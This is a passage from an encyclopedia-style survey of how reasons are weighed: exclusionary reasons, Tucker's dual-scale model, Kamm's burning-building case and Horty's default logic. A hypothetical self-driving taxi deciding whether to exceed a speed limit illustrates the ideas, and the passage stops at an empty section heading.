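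Whiting shows that people who think obligations exclude other reasons can't simply add this idea to the usual account of "ought", on which you ought to do whatever you have most reason to do. In his version of Colin's case, Kelly has promised to choose her daughter's school on educational grounds. These favour school A, but weightier reasons to do with Kelly's career favour school B, so on the usual account she ought to choose B. Her promise also gives her most reason to choose on educational grounds, so she ought to do that too. It follows that she ought to choose B on educational grounds, which is senseless, because those grounds count against B.

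Raz's revised view is that one ought always to act for an undefeated reason, meaning one that is neither outweighed by a stronger reason nor excluded. Kiesewetter objects that this definition of "undefeated" is circular, because only an undefeated exclusionary reason can exclude other reasons.

Kiesewetter then argues that exclusion never justifies acting against the balance of reasons. If Colin can both keep his promise and choose the state school, perhaps because he mistakenly believes that the state school is better for his son, he can satisfy all his reasons, and it is hard to see what would be wrong with doing so. Raz accepted this in a 2021 paper. If Colin can choose the state school only by breaking his promise, his reasons for keeping the promise compete with his reasons for choosing the school, and he should do what the stronger set supports.

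A defender of exclusion could resist this conclusion only by holding that a second-order reason, however weak, always beats a first-order one. In Kiesewetter's counter-example, a person will receive $100 if they do not act for the sake of anyone else's welfare today. They pass a drowning child and can bring themselves to save the child only by acting for the child's sake. The $100 is a second-order reason not to act for the child's sake, so on this principle they ought to let the child drown.

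The example refutes the idea that exclusion always prevails, but it is a weaker objection to the service conception. An offer of $100 doesn't show that someone would respond better to their reasons by ignoring other people's welfare, so it doesn't warrant the deference due to an authority. A critic can reply that we know the reward doesn't exclude saving a life because we have compared the importance of the two, which is weighing.

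Adams drops Raz's idea that exclusion is about motives. In his account, an excluded reason does not count towards justifying a particular kind of choice. A burger with a rotten ingredient isn't tasty, so its taste gives nobody a reason to eat it. A good burger's taste may be a reason for a vegetarian's friend to eat it, but it doesn't count towards the vegetarian's own choice, however tasty the burger is. Similarly, a jury in an American criminal court must ignore a confession that the police obtained by violating the defendant's rights, even if it is true, although a civil court may sometimes consider it. On this view, the agent does follow the balance of the reasons that count towards the choice.

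Critics find it incredible that a mere law could stop a moral reason from counting. Adams replies with the example of a driver who sees an animal suffering beside a highway where it is illegal to stop. He argues that the law excludes the suffering only as a reason to stop there. It is still a reason to call animal control, or to leave the highway and come back safely.

That does not settle whether the driver should stop illegally. Adams argues that an agent ought to do what an excluded reason favours if that reason is strong enough to outweigh the reasons for making the choice within the practice. Soldiers, for instance, must obey an order even if they privately think the mission puts civilians at too much risk. But if the order is to commit an atrocity, avoiding it matters more than being a good soldier, and they should refuse. *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict* likewise argues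 that weightier reasons, including those that a legitimate directive excludes, can defeat that directive.

These replies make exclusion more believable by letting the weight of reasons matter again. Exclusion still differs from balancing because an excluded reason normally counts for nothing instead of a little, so small excluded reasons can't break a tie or add up to a large one. Kiesewetter offers the balancing view a similar limit on how reasons add up. In a well-known example, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy one for his organs. Most people think this would be wrong, even if the surgeon could save ten or twenty. Kiesewetter suggests that the reason not to kill is stronger than the reason to save any one patient, and also prevents the reasons to save from combining against it. If so, both sides can agree that no number of slightly late passengers would justify speeding.

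### Acting for a reason, for a reason

Whiting's main objection is that nobody can respond to an exclusionary reason. He holds that something can be a reason for you to act in a certain way only if you can act in that way for that reason. Colin's promise is supposed to be a reason for choosing a school on the basis of his son's interests. To respond to it, he would have to choose the school because of his son's interests, and the promise would have to be his reason for choosing on that basis. Whiting thinks this is impossible, because "you cannot do something for a reason for a reason".

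Some everyday cases seem to show that we do this all the time. A father keeps his daughter at home because she has spots, and when asked why the spots matter, he says they mean measles. Whiting replies that the father has a single first-order reason, which his answer describes more fully. Colin might also put the book out of his mind because of his promise, but that is a mental act, and the promise would be an ordinary reason for doing it.

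Whiting supports his view with an argument about credit. Someone who does the right thing for a good reason normally deserves credit. Suppose Kelly goes to the pub because she promised to, and acts on her promise only because she will get a reward for behaving creditably. She doesn't seem to deserve credit, and Whiting concludes that she wasn't acting on the promise. A defender of exclusion could instead say that she acted on it but deserves no credit because of her further motive.

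In *Controlling our reasons* (2023), Keeling argues that we control the reasons for which we act and believe. We can't simply decide to believe that it is raining, but we can still criticise a belief as irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keeling thinks we have the same kind of control over acting for a reason, which fits how people criticise someone who does the right thing for selfish motives. In *Responding to second-order reasons* (2023), Keeling gives an account of how an agent could act on a second-order reason without merely acting on a fuller version of a first-order one, as the father does.

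Adams thinks the objection defeats Raz's version. It doesn't apply to his own, which requires only that the excluded reason play no part in justifying the choice, whether or not people can control their motives.

The objection matters less for a taxi than for Colin, because a designer can leave the passenger's lateness out of the calculation that sets the taxi's speed, whether or not the taxi could have chosen to ignore it. In practice, though, the excluded reason may affect the speed indirectly. If the calculation includes the passenger's expected rating of the trip, and late passengers give low ratings, the taxi will still speed up for people in a hurry.

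### A weighing taxi and an excluding taxi

Suppose one taxi weighs every reason and gives its obligation to keep to the speed limit a weight of 20, which includes the usual danger to other road users. A second taxi gives the obligation the same weight but excludes every reason for speeding that does not concern someone's health. The weights are again invented.

| Reason for speeding | Weight | Weighing taxi | Excluding taxi |
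|---|---|---|---|
| One passenger is late for a meeting | 5 | Obeys | Obeys |
| Four passengers are late for a flight, at 8 each | 32 | Speeds | Obeys |
| A passenger wants to reach her dying mother in time | 40 | Speeds | Obeys |
| A passenger has a broken finger | 6 | Obeys | Obeys |
| A passenger is having a heart attack | 100 | Speeds | Speeds |

The weighing taxi disobeys whenever its reasons for speeding, of any kind, add up to more than 20. The excluding taxi would obey even if forty passengers were late for the flight. It considers disobeying only when it has a reason that the obligation doesn't exclude. It must then weigh that reason, because otherwise it would speed for the broken finger too. So it still needs sensible weights, but it uses them on far fewer trips.

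The two taxis can make different mistakes. If a passenger exaggerates how much a meeting matters, the weighing taxi may speed. The excluding taxi will not, although a passenger who fakes chest pains can fool both. The excluding taxi makes mistakes when its designer excludes the wrong reasons. It treats a daughter trying to reach her dying mother exactly like a passenger with a meeting, though many people would think the daughter has a stronger reason to speed. The designer could exempt dying relatives too, but there will be other cases that nobody thought of. Another option, which Horty's default logic can express, is to exclude only reasons below a threshold, so that the taxi still considers a sufficiently serious reason of any kind.

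The choice between the designs depends largely on how accurate the taxi's weights are. If they are accurate and speeding for the flight is justified, exclusion makes the taxi wrongly refuse on two of these trips. But hurried passengers are much more common than dying relatives, so if the taxi tends to overrate a passenger's hurry, exclusion will prevent many more unjustified violations than justified ones.

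## Weighing reasons on one scale or two

The weighing taxi gave each reason a single weight and chose between two options, keeping to the limit and speeding. Many decisions about obeying are more complicated. The taxi may have a third option, such as pulling over to wait for an ambulance. People may also think the taxi is allowed to speed for a certain passenger without thinking it has to. Philosophers disagree about whether one weight per reason is enough for such cases.

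### Comparing options on a single scale

The simplest model of weighing reasons puts the reasons for an action in one pan of a balance and the reasons for its alternative in the other. Tucker (2020) calls this model Single Scale in *The Dual Scale Model of Weighing Reasons*. The most natural rule for reading the balance is that an action is permissible if the reasons for it are at least as weighty as the reasons for the alternative, and required if they are weightier. For example, if a taxi driver's reason to obey the speed limit weighs 20 and the reason to speed because a passenger is having a heart attack weighs 100, the driver is required to speed.

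When there are more than two options, the usual method is to compare them in pairs. According to the standard principle, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an option is permissible if no alternative has weightier reasons in its favour, and required if it is the only permissible option.

The taxi should compare each alternative with keeping to 50 separately, because it cannot both speed and stop. Suppose the reasons for keeping to 50 weigh 20, the reasons for speeding weigh 15, and the reasons for stopping to wait for an ambulance also weigh 15. If the taxi pooled the reasons for the two alternatives, they would outweigh the reasons for keeping to 50 by 30 to 20, even though neither alternative is better than keeping to 50.

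### When a reason's weight depends on the alternative

An example from the philosopher Frances Kamm shows that a reason may have different weights in different rounds of the tournament. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can save the child and suffer severe burns, keep your promise, or stand and watch.

The encyclopedia assigns illustrative weights of 100 to saving the child and 25 to keeping the promise. If you could only save the child or watch, it seems that you would be permitted to watch, because the burns are so severe. Avoiding them must therefore weigh at least 100, and the encyclopedia assigns it 500. But when you could also go to the café, it is wrong to stand and watch. The puzzle is how a reason that weighs at least 100 can be defeated by one that weighs 25.

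Avoiding the burns is a reason to watch rather than save the child, but not a reason to watch rather than go to the café, because you avoid the burns either way. It weighs 500 in the first comparison and 0 in the second. The reasons therefore favor the café over watching by 25 to 0, and the weak reason rules out watching even though the strong one could not. Philosophers call a reason contrastive if its weight varies with the alternative.

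A taxi also needs contrastive reasons, meaning reasons for one option rather than a specific alternative. A passenger's heart attack is a strong reason to speed to hospital rather than drive there at 50, but no reason to speed there rather than stop beside an ambulance crew parked at the next corner. A taxi that gave the heart attack a fixed weight of 100 in favour of speeding might drive past the ambulance.

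This makes the designer's job harder, because each reason may need a different weight for each pair of options, and ten options make 45 pairs. It also doesn't fully solve Kamm's case. Going to the café both keeps the promise and avoids the burns, so it outweighs saving the child by 525 to 100. On a single scale, going to the café is therefore the only permissible option, and saving the child would be wrong.

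### Justifying weight and requiring weight

This absurd result arises because a single scale allows a free choice only when the reasons are exactly tied. If two reasons weigh 5 each and one of them rises to 5.001, the single scale requires you to follow the heavier one. Many real choices stay free after such a small change. If the child in the burning building is holding a small dog, you have slightly more reason to go in, but you are still not required to.

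One explanation is that some reasons are on a par, which the encyclopedia describes as an imprecise kind of equality. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a small improvement does not normally break parity. If a career in philosophy and a career in law are on a par, they generally remain so when the philosophy job pays $100 a year more. But parity doesn't explain why you are permitted to watch when saving the child is clearly better. If saving the child is better, you presumably have weightier reason to do it, so watching would be forbidden on a single scale.

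We could also keep the single scale but read it differently. Tucker describes a rule on which an action is permissible unless the reasons against it are more than twice as heavy as the reasons for it. For the passenger who wants to reach her dying mother, the reason for speeding weighed 40 and the reason for keeping to the limit weighed 20. Under this rule the taxi may speed or obey, because 40 is not more than twice 20. It must still speed for the heart attack, which weighs 100. The designer wanted the taxi to have some freedom to obey when the reasons for speeding are stronger, but the rule also gives it some freedom to speed when they are weaker. If a passenger's hurry weighs only 12, the taxi may break the limit, because 20 is less than twice 12.

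To separate these effects, Tucker builds on a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. A reason's justifying weight is how strongly it tends to make an action permissible, and its requiring weight is how strongly it tends to make the alternatives impermissible. The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a choice between eating at a restaurant and donating enough to feed five hungry children. Your enjoyment of the meal seems enough to make eating out permissible, so it has substantial justifying weight. But it wouldn't require you to eat out even if the donation would feed only one child, so it has little requiring weight.

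Tucker's model, called Dual Scale, compares two options as follows:

- A is permissible against B if the justifying weight for A is at least the requiring weight for B.
- B is impermissible against A if the requiring weight for A is greater than the justifying weight for B.

When an agent must choose between A and B, A is required if it is permissible and B is not. The justifying weight for A competes with the requiring weight for B, which tends to make A impermissible. It doesn't compete with the justifying weight for B, because both actions can be permissible. If every reason has as much justifying weight as requiring weight, the two-scale model gives the same verdicts as a single scale.

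Suppose the reason to avoid the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, written 500/5, and the reason to save the child has weights of 100/100. Watching is permissible because the justifying weight of avoiding the burns (500) is at least the requiring weight of saving the child (100). Saving the child is also permissible because its justifying weight (100) is at least the requiring weight of avoiding the burns (5). If the dog raises the reason for going in to 110/110, both options remain permissible. Watching becomes impermissible only if the requiring weight of the reason for going in exceeds 500.

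*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to all three of Kamm's options, using the figure of 500/0 that Tucker's *The Weight of Reasons* (2025) gives for the burns. Going to the café is permissible against saving the child, because its justifying weight of 525 exceeds the child's requiring weight of 100. Saving the child is also permissible against the café, because its justifying weight of 100 exceeds the promise's requiring weight of 25. Watching is not permissible against the café, because its justifying weight of 0 is less than that 25. So, as most people would expect, you may save the child or keep your promise, but you may not stand and watch.

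The same method deals with Horton's All or Nothing Problem. You can save two children, or only one of them, and you would suffer the same terrible harm either way. It seems permissible to save neither, but wrong to save just one. The harm justifies saving neither child, but it doesn't support saving one rather than both, since you would suffer it in either case. The second child's life therefore makes saving only one impermissible. In *Beyond reasons and obligations*, Knoks and Streit offer a formal solution that also lets some reasons justify an action without requiring it.

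For an agent bound by rules, the second weight allows for violations that are permissible but not required. Suppose the speed limit has weights of 20/20 and a passenger's heart attack has 100/100. Speeding is permissible because the heart attack's first weight, 100, is at least the limit's second weight, 20. Obeying is not permissible because the limit's first weight, 20, is less than the heart attack's second weight, 100. If the reason for speeding is instead a daughter's wish to reach her dying mother, with weights of 40/5, both options are permissible, since 40 is at least 20 and 20 is at least 5. A designer might choose these weights if they thought the daughter's reason could excuse the taxi for speeding but nobody could blame it for keeping to the limit.

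### Obeying, posting in secret or protesting

Slavkovik and colleagues use the dual scale to model an agent deciding whether to disobey. They borrow only its structure, not Tucker's ethics. Their example is the platform that bans images of female nipples. An activist can obey, post the images while trying to avoid notice, or post them openly as a protest and accept the penalty. The table gives their weights for two of the three comparisons.

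| Comparison | Reason | Justifying weight | Requiring weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest over obeying | Public health | 3 | 2 |
| | Pressure for reform | 3 | 2 |
| | Taking an open stance | 2 | 1 |
| | **Total** | **8** | **5** |
| Obeying over protest | Avoiding a ban | 2 | 2 |
| | Preserving general compliance | 2 | 1 |
| | **Total** | **4** | **3** |
| Protest over covert posting | Pressure for reform | 4 | 3 |
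| | Taking an open stance | 2 | 1 |
| | **Total** | **6** | **4** |
| Covert posting over protest | Lower chance of detection | 2 | 2 |
| | Milder expected sanction | 1 | 2 |
| | **Total** | **3** | **4** |

Compared with obeying, protest is permissible because its justifying weight of 8 is at least the requiring weight of 3 for obeying. Obeying is impermissible because its justifying weight of 4 is less than the requiring weight of 5 for protest. Compared with covert posting, protest is permissible because its justifying weight of 6 is at least the requiring weight of 4 for covert posting. Covert posting is impermissible because its justifying weight of 3 is less than the requiring weight of 4 for protest. The activist is therefore required to protest.

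The weights are contrastive, meaning that a reason's weight depends on which alternative an option is compared with. Public health is missing from the comparison with covert posting, presumably because covert posts would also spread the health information. Pressure for reform has more weight in the comparison with covert posting than in the comparison with obeying.

The permission to protest is much more secure than the requirement to protest. The requiring weight for obeying would have to rise from 3 to more than 8 before protest became impermissible against it. But if just one of the justifying weights for obeying rose by 1, such as preserving general compliance from 2 to 3, their total would be 5. The requiring weight for protest, also 5, would no longer exceed that total, so obeying would become permissible against protest.

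Such an increase is easy to support because the table lists avoiding a ban and preserving general compliance as reasons to obey, but gives no weight to the obligation itself. If the activist agreed to the platform's rules when opening the account, that agreement might well deserve a justifying weight of 1. A difference this small is also hard to defend without a reliable way to set the numbers, which is a separate problem.

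Slavkovik and colleagues give no table comparing obeying with covert posting. With their original weights, this doesn't affect the result, because protest defeats both. After the increase, obeying is permissible against protest, but to be permissible overall it must also be permissible against covert posting, and there are no weights to settle that. If covert posting defeated obeying, protest would again be the only permissible option. The missing comparison would also decide what to do if the activist couldn't protest, for example because the platform had limited the account to private messages.

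The totals in the other tables can't supply what is missing, because reasons are contrastive, which means that a reason's weight depends on the alternatives being compared. Avoiding a ban may have a different weight when the alternative is open protest than when it is a post that the moderators might never notice.

### When weights can be added

Slavkovik and colleagues add up the weights for each option, but addition is sometimes a mistake. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone deciding whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but rain makes the heat easier to bear, so together they may be a weaker reason than either alone. If heat weighs 5 and rain weighs 4, the total might be 3 instead of 9.

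A common reply is that the misery of the run is the fundamental reason, and that heat and rain matter only because of how miserable they would make it. The agent should therefore estimate how miserable a hot, wet run would be and weigh that once.

Some fundamental reasons can't be added either. The fact that shooting Vic would cause him pain is a reason not to shoot him, and so is the fact that it would cause him severe pain. Neither reason is more fundamental than the other, but they overlap because the severe pain includes the pain.

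Tucker proposes a more careful principle, Restricted Addition. When the circumstances are held fixed, an agent may add fundamental reasons that do not overlap, provided they are reasons for maximal options. A maximal option specifies everything within the agent's control that could affect whether the action is permissible. "Speed" is not a maximal option for a taxi because it leaves open whether the taxi slows down at junctions. "Speed to the hospital, slowing down at junctions" is closer to one.

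Holding the circumstances fixed matters because some facts change the weight of a reason without being reasons themselves. Someone's need for help is a reason to help them, and a stronger one if nobody else is nearby. Similarly, a taxi deciding whether to speed should give its passenger's emergency more weight if no ambulance is available. If it also treated the lack of an ambulance as a separate reason to speed, it would count the same fact twice.

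An agent can also double count by treating each piece of evidence as a separate reason. If a passenger is pale, sweating and clutching her chest, all three signs should raise the taxi's estimate of how likely a heart attack is, but the taxi should count her possible death only once.

The protest table may contain a similar mistake. Public health and pressure for reform together give protest a requiring weight of 4 against obeying. If reform matters only because it would improve public health, the two may overlap. Without the entry for reform, protest has 5/3 against obeying's 4/3. Protest is still permissible, since 5 is at least 3, but no longer required, since 3 is less than 4. Slavkovik and colleagues can avoid this result if the first entry covers only the good done by the posts themselves and the second covers only the good a new rule would do. An agent using such a table would need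 to track which good each entry covers.

The reasons for covert posting may overlap as well. A lower chance of detection and a milder expected sanction are separate reasons only if the sanction is calculated for people who have been caught. Otherwise, the chance of detection is counted twice. That mistake would favour covert posting, so correcting it would only strengthen the case for protest.

### General principles for weighing

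In *Reason-Based Detachment*, Knoks and van der Torre compare methods of weighing reasons by the general principles they satisfy, because working through examples can't show how a method will behave in cases that nobody has tried. They extend the term "detachment" to the step from a set of reasons to a verdict. For them, a reason consists of a consideration, an action, and a plus or minus sign that shows whether the consideration counts for or against the action. A balancing operation takes the reasons and returns a plus, a minus or a zero, where zero means that neither side wins.

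They define eight operations. The simplest counts the reasons on each side. Another, Default Negative, returns a minus unless more reasons count for the action than against it. If the action is breaking a rule, an agent using this operation obeys whenever the numbers are equal. This violates Neutrality, the principle that swapping all the pluses and minuses must reverse the verdict. A cautious designer may be happy to give up Neutrality, since it treats obeying and disobeying as equally good starting points.

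A third operation, Threshold, returns a plus once there are 100 reasons for the action, however many count against it. Tucker rejects a similar rule for weights, on which an action is permissible whenever the reasons for it weigh at least 100. A requiring weight of 1,000 against the action exceeds a justifying weight of 100 for it, and a rule that permits the action anyway doesn't weigh the two against each other. An agent that used this rule to decide whether to obey a speed limit would speed even through a crowd if its passenger were ill enough.

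All eight operations satisfy Unanimity, the principle that if all the reasons bearing on an action have the same sign, the verdict has that sign too. Knoks and van der Torre point out that even this can be questioned. In one version of their example about going for a run, heat and rain are each a reason not to go, but together they make it sensible to go. Anyone who wants to keep Unanimity has to say that the example misdescribes the reasons, perhaps because the runner's misery is the reason that really matters.

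de Wit, Knoks and van der Torre, in *Toward a Principle-Based Analysis of Dual-Scale Detachment*, extend the comparison to Tucker's model. They test four kinds of system against 11 principles and find that the single scale satisfies Unanimity, NoDilemmas and NotBothWays, while the dual scale satisfies none of the three. Their short paper does not define the last two. NoDilemmas presumably rules out cases where an action and its alternative are both impermissible, but the exact content of NotBothWays is harder to guess.

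Unanimity could fail when a reason has no requiring weight. Suppose the only reason bearing on a choice is that you would enjoy a biscuit, and that this reason has weights of 5/0. You may eat the biscuit or leave it, because no requiring weight counts against leaving it. You have a free choice even though all your reasons are on one side. This seems right for biscuits, so the failure is not obviously a defect.

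### When obeying and disobeying are both wrong

Failing NoDilemmas is more troubling for anyone building an agent. Suppose an operator sends out a taxi without enough charge, and it has to make a long stop on the way to hospital. Its patient will now get there in time only if it speeds. The speed limit has a justifying weight of 20 and a requiring weight of 20. The patient's life has a requiring weight of 100, but the designer gives it a justifying weight of only 10, reasoning that an operator who created the emergency can't rely on it to excuse a violation.

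The taxi does wrong whether it obeys or speeds. Obeying is impermissible because its justifying weight of 20 is less than 100, and speeding is impermissible because its justifying weight of 10 is less than 20.

If options A and B are both impermissible, as in this dilemma, then A's justifying weight is less than B's requiring weight, and B's justifying weight is less than A's requiring weight. The total justifying weight is therefore less than the total requiring weight, so at least one reason must have more requiring than justifying weight. Yu and colleagues prove a corresponding result in their formal system. A designer can thus rule out dilemmas between two options by never giving a reason more requiring than justifying weight.

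The weights in the protest example do not follow this rule, because a milder expected sanction is weighted 1/2. They cause no dilemma there, since protest is permissible against both alternatives.

With three options, the rule is no longer enough, and even a single scale can produce a dilemma if reasons are contrastive. If A beats B by 10 to 5, B beats C by 10 to 5, and C beats A by 10 to 5, each option loses once, so none is permissible. Yu and colleagues show that this can't happen among finitely many options if the reasons for each option and their weights stay the same whatever the alternative, and no reason has more requiring weight than justifying weight. But Kamm's case was an argument for letting the reasons change with the alternative, so anyone who accepts that argument can't rely on this result.

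Tucker argues that a model of weighing should be able to represent the view that dilemmas exist, because someone who holds it may be wrong about how much certain reasons weigh without being confused about what weighing is. He doesn't claim that the view is true. In Tucker's example, a man has cheated on his fiancée once, and the woman he slept with is now pregnant. The man must choose between the two relationships, and either choice may wrong someone.

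The argument is good philosophy, but the taxi still has to choose whether to speed. Its designer could tell it to choose the option with the smaller shortfall. Speeding falls short by 10 and obeying by 80, so it would speed. The designer could also reconsider the weights. The operator's negligence in leaving the battery empty is a good reason to hold the operator responsible, but it is hard to see why it should weaken the patient's life as a justification for speeding. With 100/100 for the patient, the taxi is required to speed.

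### Choosing among several permissible options

When the daughter wants to reach her dying mother, the taxi may either speed or obey on the dual scale, but it still has to choose. The philosopher Daniel Muñoz suggests that the better option is the one with more requiring weight. In Kamm's case, saving the child (100) is better than watching (5), which explains why we admire someone who saves the child even though they didn't have to. For the taxi, obeying (20) is better than speeding (5).

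Slavkovik and colleagues use a third kind of weight, called commending weight, which their agent applies only to rank options it has already found permissible. The activist doesn't need it because protest is the only permissible option, but the taxi would, and its designer would have to provide another set of numbers.

Yu and colleagues represent the options as a graph. Streit, de Wit and Knoks (2023), in *Reasons in Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, had already proposed replacing the metaphor of scales with a model from formal argumentation, which studies how arguments attack and defend one another. In Yu and colleagues' version, each option is an argument, and one option attacks another if it makes the other impermissible. The permissible options are those that nothing attacks. In Kamm's case, the only attack is by the café option on the watching option, so the café and saving the child are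 both permissible.

The graph also shows that the tournament assumes an impermissible option can make another option impermissible. Suppose that, after the change in weights, covert posting does defeat obeying. Protest still defeats covert posting, so covert posting is impermissible, but Tucker's rule still rules out obeying because covert posting defeats it. Standard argumentation theory would instead accept obeying, because protest defends it by attacking its only attacker. Yu and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree under certain conditions, including that reasons keep their weights whatever the alternative, but these conditions don't hold in the protest example.

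To choose among permissible options, they compare margins. An option's margin is its justifying weight minus the requiring weight of its rival. In their example, a judge is deciding which parent should have custody of a child. The child's stronger bond with the father has a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, while the better schools near the mother's home have weights of 6 and 2. Both choices are permissible. The father's margin is 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother's is 6 − 3 = 3, so the father gets custody.

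This works for custody but gives a strange result in Kamm's case. The café has a margin of 525 − 100 = 425 over saving the child, and saving the child has a margin of 100 − 25 = 75 over the café. An agent that followed the larger margin would meet its friend and leave the child in the fire, because avoiding the burns has so much justifying weight. That weight was supposed only to make it permissible not to save the child, but here it determines what the agent does.

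The taxi's choice depends on the same question. Speeding for the daughter has a margin of 40 − 20 = 20, and obeying has a margin of 20 − 5 = 15, so the taxi speeds if it compares margins. It obeys if it follows Muñoz's rule. If the designer gave the daughter's reason a low requiring weight to make speeding optional, Muñoz's rule fits that purpose better, since it doesn't turn the permission back into a recommendation. Under that rule, the taxi will also never use the permission unless the designer adds another reason to speed.

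### Objections to having two weights

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum objects that if reasons can justify without requiring, agents could switch between options arbitrarily. A taxi that may either speed or obey could speed for one daughter and not for the next, with no relevant difference between them. Gert and Tucker have replied to him. A machine's designer can also adopt a fixed policy for optional cases, such as always obeying, which would at least treat the two daughters alike.

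Other critics, including Matt Bedke and Justin Snedegar, accept that a reason may have more justifying than requiring weight but doubt that these weights can explain what an agent ought to do. By definition, the weights determine only what is permissible and what is required, but we often think one of two permissible actions is better. The disagreement between Muñoz's rule and the comparison of margins supports their doubt. Defenders of the two weights need to add a principle for ranking permissible options.

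Selim Berker raises a more general objection. He argues that reasons for belief do not combine in the same way as reasons for action. If two routes to the hospital are equally fast, the taxi may take either. But suppose one sensor indicates that the passenger is having a heart attack, an equally reliable sensor indicates that she is only asleep, and the taxi has no other evidence. The taxi should then suspend judgement rather than believe whichever it likes. Tied reasons for belief therefore seem to require a third option, which tied reasons for action do not. This threatens the two weights because Tucker offers them as a model for weighing reasons of every kind.

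The best reply is that the tie exists only between the two beliefs. Suspending judgement is a third option, and if reasons are contrastive, the two beliefs can tie with each other and both lose to it. The support for believing in a heart attack rather than suspending judgement depends on how far the evidence favours a heart attack over sleep. When the sensors are evenly matched, the evidence favours neither, while the risk of error favours suspending judgement. According to the encyclopedia, Snedegar and Tucker are among those who explain such cases with contrastive reasons, though others explain them differently. If the reply failed, the taxi would need one method for deciding what to believe about its passenger and another for deciding how fast to drive. That would refute the claim that a single model covers all reasons, but the dual scale could still be the right model for action.

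Tucker also argues that anyone who talks of weighing reasons must distinguish a reason's weight in making an action permissible from its weight in making the action required. The two are different even if every reason has both in equal measure, just as having three sides and having three angles are different properties although every triangle has both. Supporters of the single scale can accept this and still say that the two weights always come in the same proportion, so an agent needs to keep track of only one. The dispute is then about particular cases, such as whether a passenger's wish to reach her dying mother can justify speeding without requiring it. If it can, the proportion varies, and one number per reason isn't enough.

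## Ranking obligations and reasons by priority

Both the single scale and the dual scale need numbers, and a small change in the numbers can alter the verdict, as it did for the activist. Many philosophers reply that the weight of a reason need not be a number. John Horty objects that this leaves the main question open. We can add and compare numbers, but if weights are something else, "weighing" is only a metaphor until someone specifies the function that turns the separate weights into a verdict.

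Horty's *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* considers reasons alongside two established tools for understanding deliberation, deductive logic and decision theory. Everyday talk of reasons might be shorthand for one of these, but Horty thinks it could also describe deliberation accurately as it is. In that case, reasons need their own rules for reaching conclusions. Horty takes these rules from default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. He uses priorities instead of weights, so when two rules conflict, the agent needs to know which one prevails but not by how much.

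### Default theories

A default rule supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. Thomason's review of Horty's 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults* illustrates this with an example from Reiter. Suppose all we know about Richard Nixon is that he was a Quaker and a Republican. One default rule is that Quakers are pacifists, and another is that Republicans are not. These rules would yield a contradiction in ordinary logic, but in default logic they yield two alternative sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he isn't.

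A default theory has three parts: a set W of facts, a set D of defaults and a priority ordering <. A default d has the form X ⇒ Y, where X is its premise and Y its conclusion, and d < d′ means that d′ has priority over d. The ordering may leave some pairs unranked. A scenario S is any set of defaults from D that the agent might rely on. Writing ⊢ for "logically implies", Horty classifies each default d relative to a scenario:

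- Triggered: W ∪ Conclusion(S) ⊢ Premise(d). The facts and the scenario's conclusions establish the default's premise.
- Conflicted: W ∪ Conclusion(S) ⊢ ¬Conclusion(d). They contradict its conclusion.
- Defeated: there is a triggered default d′ such that d < d′ and W ∪ {Conclusion(d′)} ⊢ ¬Conclusion(d). A default with higher priority contradicts it.
- Binding: d is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated.

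A proper scenario contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it, so S = Binding(S). The agent must also be able to build the scenario from the facts, applying each default only after establishing its premise. Otherwise the default "if the passenger is ill, the passenger is ill" could supply its own premise.

### Two proper scenarios

Let Z mean that the taxi is in a 50 km/h zone, E that its passenger has a medical emergency, and L that the taxi keeps to the limit. The facts are Z and E. The defaults are d1 (Z ⇒ L) and d2 (E ⇒ ¬L). If neither default has priority, there are four scenarios to test.

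| Scenario | Triggered | Conflicted | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither default | d1, d2 | None | d1, d2 | No |
| d1 | d1, d2 | d2 | d1 | Yes |
| d2 | d1, d2 | d1 | d2 | Yes |
| d1 and d2 | d1, d2 | d1, d2 | None | No |

The taxi could respond credulously by picking one of the two proper scenarios and acting on it. It would then have a single obligation, but its choice would be arbitrary, and an identical taxi might choose differently.

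An agent could also accept both conflicting obligations, as a bold reasoner does in input/output logic. This doesn't make everything obligatory, because each obligation has to come from a single consistent scenario.

A sceptical taxi, which accepts only what every proper scenario supports, again has no obligation about its speed. Scepticism is more useful when the scenarios have something in common. If one default sends the taxi to the nearest hospital and another sends it to a hospital with a heart unit, the sceptical taxi still ought to go to one of the two.

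According to Thomason, Horty shows that the arguments against moral conflicts fail, and that keeping the conflict and being sceptical are both viable accounts of "ought". Thomason doubts that either suits an agent that has to form a plan. Some plans are better than others, so the agent needs a reasoned way to choose between them. It also can't just do what all the plans have in common, because that may not be a coherent plan. If one plan is to drive to hospital and another is to meet an ambulance round the corner, the common part may be only pulling away from the kerb.

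### Fixed priorities

Now suppose the designer gives priority to the emergency, so that d1 < d2. The scenario containing only d1 fails the test, because d2 is triggered, has higher priority and contradicts d1. The scenario containing only d2 still passes and is the only proper scenario, so the taxi ought to speed.

Default d1 is defeated but still triggered. Horty identifies reasons with the premises of triggered defaults, so being in a 50 km/h zone remains a reason to keep to the limit. This fits the idea of a justified violation better than deleting the losing norm would. But the theory no longer implies that the taxi ought to keep to 50 km/h. To record the breach, a designer would have to log separately that the speed limit applied and the taxi broke it.

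Priorities don't add up as weights do. For a taxi that weighs reasons, four passengers late for a flight could together outweigh the speed limit. If each passenger's lateness is a default with lower priority than the limit, even forty late passengers cannot defeat it. A designer who thinks the number of passengers should matter can write a separate, ranked default for large groups. The designer must decide in advance which combinations of reasons deserve their own rule, but no longer has to justify choosing a weight of 8 over 7.

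Probabilities are also hard to fit into a priority ranking. Suppose the taxi presumes by default that an unresponsive passenger is having an emergency. Whenever a passenger doesn't answer, d2 will then defeat the speed limit, exactly as if a doctor had confirmed a heart attack. Yet few of the emergency calls about sleeping robotaxi passengers end with a trip to hospital. An agent that weighed reasons could discount the emergency by its probability. Thomason points out that defaults are not probabilities, even very high ones, and that we have no good theory of how an agent should learn them. It is hard to tell whether a case is evidence against a default or merely an exception to it. A better default for the silent passenger would have the taxi call its remote assistant.

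### Priorities that depend on the circumstances

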